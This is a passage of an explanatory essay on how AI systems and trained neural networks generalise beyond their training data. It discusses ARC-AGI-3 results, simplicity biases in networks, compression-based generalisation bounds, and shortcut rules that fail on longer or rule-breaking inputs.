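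The leading systems no longer fit neatly into either of Li and colleagues' categories. Astra's notes under the Standard harness used its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two mechanisms in the order they must happen. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. The shorthand is an explicit model of the game, as a program would be, but Astra works out its consequences itself rather than running it through an interpreter.

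Systems that can run code do write programs. In a separate set-up called PRO-LONG, Astra built a maze solver for one game, added code for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize awarded the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for open-source entries up to the end of June, to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python in a live session. Both systems use a form of propose-and-verify, in which they can correct the program after each new observation.

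With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. Still, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

Shifted primality raised a doubt that also applies to high scores on new games. Guanghan Ning ran Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where its lead over older models was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, when it had almost nothing to infer them from. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what Anthropic's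 training data contained.

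## Which rule a trained network carries beyond its data

A reader can work out from the text of a program written by a language model what it will do with a longer input, but a trained network has no such text. Its weights compute one of the rules, usually very many, that fit the training data. The main evidence of which rule it computes is its behavior on new inputs.

### Networks can fit anything

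In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on standard collections of photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. One of these collections, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so its random labels amount to about 166,000 bits that a network can only memorise. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also classified new images well.

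The hypothesis class of such a network therefore rules out almost nothing, so the finite-class bound gives no useful guarantee. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* why training does not confine the network to a small part of that class. A small class cannot fit random labels, so a network confined to one would have made many errors on its randomly labelled training images, but these networks made almost none. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three standard devices for preventing memorisation, including weight decay. Without them, the networks did slightly worse on new images but still very well.

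The difficulty is clearer when labels are noisy. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random, so that even the best rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error but an error of at least 10% on new data. The gap stays at least that large however many examples the network gets, so no theorem can explain the network's success by proving that the gap shrinks to zero. Researchers call it benign interpolation when a network fits all its training data, including the noise, and still predicts well.

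This problem is often milder in larger networks, even though they can represent more bad rules that fit the data. In experiments that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues published in 2019, the error on new data first fell as the model grew, then rose until the model was just large enough to fit all its training data, and then fell again. As a model grows, the simplest fitting rule it can represent may get simpler but not more complex, so the second fall makes sense if training tends to find simple rules.

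Singhal and colleagues' network memorised its training strings for 10-parity and did no better than chance on new ones, so whatever leads networks to a good rule for photographs does not lead them to one for 10-parity.

### Random weights produce simple functions

Which rule a trained network carries beyond its data may depend partly on a bias present before training starts. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network of ten layers with 40 neurons each, and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a compression method related to zip could shorten its table.

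With ordinary starting weights, the probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a random network is about as likely to have one level of complexity as another. By contrast, a learner that picked among all functions with equal probability would almost never pick a simple one.

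The cancellation is sensitive to how fast probability falls with complexity. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with a complexity of 128 would together be about 7,000 times as likely as those with a complexity near zero. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias in this way by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, and the network could still express every function. With the range eight times as wide, they estimate that the simplest functions were still 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. Even at that ratio, each of the simplest functions would turn up only about once in 34 trillion draws.

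They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit the 64 training answers.

| Learner | Simple target | Very complex target |
|---|---|---|
| picks evenly among the functions that fit | chance | chance |
| network, ordinary starting weights | low error | poor |
| network, starting weights eight times as wide | much higher error | poor |

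The ordinary network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the other usually learned a more complex one. Mingard and colleagues then discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit, the error of the learner that picks evenly grew steadily. The ordinary network's error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to admit the target, because it rarely learned complicated functions.

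A simple calculation predicted well where SGD would end up, for several targets and training sizes. It multiplies the probability that a wrong function fits all the training examples by how often random weights produce functions of the same complexity. So in this small system SGD behaves much as if it drew random weights until it found some that fit.

This evidence is better than a correlation because the experimenters changed the bias while keeping the hypothesis class fixed. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks did worse, as expected, when they had more layers or their starting weights were drawn from a wider distribution, but the experimenters could not do the full calculation for these images. Mingard and colleagues also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, and they think the success of systems such as GPT-4 probably owes much to other biases that come from the optimiser.

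### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay may also select which rule a network applies beyond its data, since it pushes the network towards small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network, the length of the shortest program for a function determines the minimum total size of the weights needed to compute it.

The network is a transformer that applies the same block over and over, with a context that grows by one position at each step, so that it can run any program. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, then as K grows

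smallest possible Σ |weight/δ|ᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K

where p = 2 gives the squared size that weight decay penalises, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof goes in both directions. Suppose a network has W non-zero weights, each of which adds at least 1 to the sum on the left. Listing the position and value of each non-zero weight turns the network into a program. A position takes about log₂ W bits and a value takes a fixed number, so the program has about W·log₂ W bits and K cannot be much larger than that. In the other direction, Musat builds a network that stores a given program in the positions of its non-zero weights, with almost log₂ W bits per non-zero weight.

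The approximation improves slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 50,000, while solving W·log₂ W = 1,000,000 gives about 63,000. For the 60-bit formula of the running generator, the terms that the theorem neglects would be much larger than the result.

The larger limitation is that the theorem describes the best network, which training may not find. Musat shows that, with a suitable penalty, the best network compresses the data about as well as the most probable program under Solomonoff's weighting. But he doubts that common random distributions of network weights reproduce Solomonoff's preference as a whole. His result and the seven-bit experiments therefore support each other less directly than they seem to.

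### A guarantee for rules that compress

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that decades-old theory already covers a learner with a huge hypothesis class and a soft preference within it. The learner gives each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

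holds for every rule at once. The number of rules does not appear. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, then ln 1/P(h) is about 0.69 for each bit in the compressed file of the trained network, plus a small correction.

For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 99% confidence, this gives:

| Network with no training errors | Compressed size | Guaranteed error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| very compressible | 180 bytes | at most 10% |
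| fairly compressible | 4.5 kilobytes | at most 50% |
| has memorised random labels | at least 21 kilobytes | none (the bound exceeds 100%) |

Guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the middle row gives a weak but real guarantee. The same inequality is consistent with both halves of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because it gives a guarantee for a rule that compresses but not for a memorised list, even though both come from the same hypothesis class.

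The bound also applies when labels are noisy, but it is loose. If 10% of the labels are wrong, storing the corrections takes at least 0.79 bits per image, so the total storage grows in proportion to the number of images. The second term of the bound therefore stays at 52 percentage points or more, however large the dataset. That is far above the 10% error that the noise makes unavoidable, so the theory is consistent with benign interpolation but doesn't explain why it works as well as it does.

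None of this is specific to networks. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty of γʲ·wⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1, so the penalty is heavier on higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty sets every coefficient from x² upwards to zero. Otherwise, the higher powers are still available. On three test problems and at every sample size, this polynomial did at least as well as one limited to degree 2 and one of degree 15 without the penalty. With degree 150, the same method can fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured data reasonably well.

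### Is it Occam's razor?

Mingard and colleagues call the preference they measured an Occam's razor, and other researchers describe their findings in similar terms. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this name makes it easy to miss a gap in the argument. The classical theorems relate the size of a class of functions to the gap between training error and error on new data, without assuming anything about how simple the world is. In the new accounts, simplicity is a property of a single function, such as small weights or a short description. Calling a preference for such functions an Occam's razor suggests that they will predict well, which is the claim that needs proof.

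They also argue that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, a problem that had already caused trouble for Solomonoff induction. For example, you can produce the whole table of answers for seven-bit parity by starting with 0 and, seven times over, appending a copy of everything so far with zeros and ones exchanged. This gives 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on, up to 128 answers. Few tables have shorter instructions in a language like Python, yet large parities are extremely hard for a network to learn by gradient descent.

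Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the bound for compressible rules, though it applies to individual networks, gives a good guarantee only if some rule that fits the data is short under the weights assigned to rules in advance. Whether such a rule exists depends on the problem, and none exists for random labels.

They discuss several ways to supply that fact. One is to claim that the world is simple, but this is hard to believe in general, and it can't explain why networks succeed if it is inferred from their success. Another is to point to how people select and standardise data, though that fits curated photographs better than text gathered from the internet. A more modest approach is to look for structure in one kind of data at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that photographs share particular statistical patterns that deep networks are good at exploiting.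 Damien Teney and colleagues found that the usual bias towards simplicity is close to the best available for classifying images but not for learning from tables.

The objection is valid but leaves much of the explanation intact. Mingard and colleagues claimed that a network's bias towards simple functions succeeds when the data are structured, and by varying both the bias and the data they could predict which networks would fail on which targets. Their account explains why one network generalises and another does not, but not why photographs or sentences follow rules that are simple for networks. Using the word "Occam" does not help to explain that.

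Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of accessibility is the strongest reply to the complaint about language. In their 19-number example, a learner could settle on the rule x after a single observation, that 4 goes to 4. It had no accessible way to single out the rival cubic until it had all three observations, because specifying that cubic takes about as much information as the observations themselves. This gives the learner a reason to prefer x that does not depend on finding it elegant.

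But their guarantee covers only an ideal predictor, and they acknowledge that little connects it to real networks. They cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that an unusually large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute any given function that a much narrower network could also compute. They also cite a theorem by Arthur Jacot that relates the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. It is still unknown whether the preference extends to all short programs, or whether ordinary training minimises the quantity in Jacot's theorem.

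### Two rules that part on longer inputs

If two rules both fit the training data, each gives those data a probability of 1, so the data don't change the odds set by the bias. If the probability of a function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits, a shortcut that is ten bits simpler than the true rule is about a thousand times as likely to be learned. More examples don't change these odds if the two rules agree on all of them. If the rules disagree on one example in a thousand, the shortcut has a 37% chance of fitting all of 1,000 examples and less than a 1% chance of fitting all of 5,000.

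A string of brackets is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. A shortcut rule accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one and has equal numbers of both. The two rules agree on all 30 strings of one to four brackets, so a learner given all 30 with correct labels has no evidence for either rule over the other.

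They first disagree at length six, on the string)((), which the shortcut wrongly accepts. For longer strings of length 2n, the fraction of accepted strings that really are balanced is 2(2n − 1)/(n(n + 1)):

| Length | Strings the shortcut accepts | Share that are balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 70 | 60% |
| 20 | 48,620 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 8% |

A test on random strings would miss this, because most random strings of length 100 fail both rules and the shortcut labels 98% of them correctly. A single test on `)(()` distinguishes the two rules.

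Which rule counts as simpler depends on the learner. In Python, a short program can implement the true rule by deleting "()" until nothing changes and then checking that the string is empty. A transformer forms averages over its whole input, so it should be able to compare the total numbers of opening and closing parentheses easily, while checking every prefix of the string requires a more complex mechanism. If so, the bias toward simple rules that helps a transformer with other tasks would lead it to the shortcut here.

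Research on length generalisation is consistent with this. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues described a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out easily. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in this language solves the task at every length. The conjecture fitted most of the successes and failures known at the time. They also got networks to generalise much further by changing the format of difficult tasks, including addition and parity, so that shorter programs could solve them. Program length in this language measures simplicity roughly by what a transformer can easily compute, though its link to generalisation remains a conjecture about a tendency. The conjecture may also explain why Singhal and colleagues' networks did so much worse than Python programs on longer strings.

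A test string can differ from the training data by breaking a rule as well as by being longer. In 2024, Anna Mészáros and colleagues tested what they call rule extrapolation. They trained small language models on artificial languages that obey two rules at once. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a and b, and every a comes before every b. They then gave a model an opening such as "ba", which breaks the rule about order, and checked whether its continuation still made the numbers equal. No training string shows how to continue such an opening, so the model's choice comes from its bias. The type of network that best followed the remaining rule varied by language, and it was not always the transformer. These were small models trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence of how a large commercial model would treat a broken rule.

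### New inputs, new settings and new families

The conclusions that the training data can support depend on what has changed since training. Suppose a network has learned, from a random half of the 2048 pairs, to give the successor of a number in the running sequence. A number from the other half is a new input from the same source, so the ordinary bounds apply. A held-out sample also measures the error directly, even if nobody knows which rule the network found.

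Changing the multiplier from 293 to 297 gives a new setting of a known family. The old examples contain no information about 297, so a network with a single rule in its weights will be wrong, however well it did before. A network trained on many multipliers, like Tao and colleagues', can handle a new one. This ability depends on the sample of settings used in training, so adding a thousand sequences with the old multiplier doesn't help with the new one. A valid test has to hold out whole settings, as theirs did.

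The edge of a family can be hard to see. The formula given earlier, which predicts every full-period generator with modulus 2048 from its last seven numbers, works for 293 and for 297. With a multiplier of 295, an increment of 1033 and a seed of 1, the sequence runs

1, 1328, 1625, 1176, 1841, 1408, 649, 2024

and the formula predicts 552 in place of 2024. It is wrong at every later step as well, because it relies on a − 1 being divisible by 4, and 294 is not. Its answers always have the right last six binary digits, so somebody who checked only whether they were odd or even would notice nothing. A network that had settled on this formula would have passed every test on full-period generators.

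When a rule comes from a new family, the training examples give it no direct support, so the network's success depends on what its bias shares with that rule. Cowsik and colleagues' network got better at predicting real text without training on any, which suggests that a broad enough training family leaves fewer rules entirely unfamiliar. The language model's failure on shifted primality shows that the bias can also share too little with a new rule to help.

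Whether a change counts as a new setting or a new family also depends on the learner. A modulus of 2000 is a new setting only for a learner that treats the modulus as a variable. Nobody has specified the boundary between settings and families for a trained network, and in Tao and colleagues' experiments it depended partly on the number of layers.
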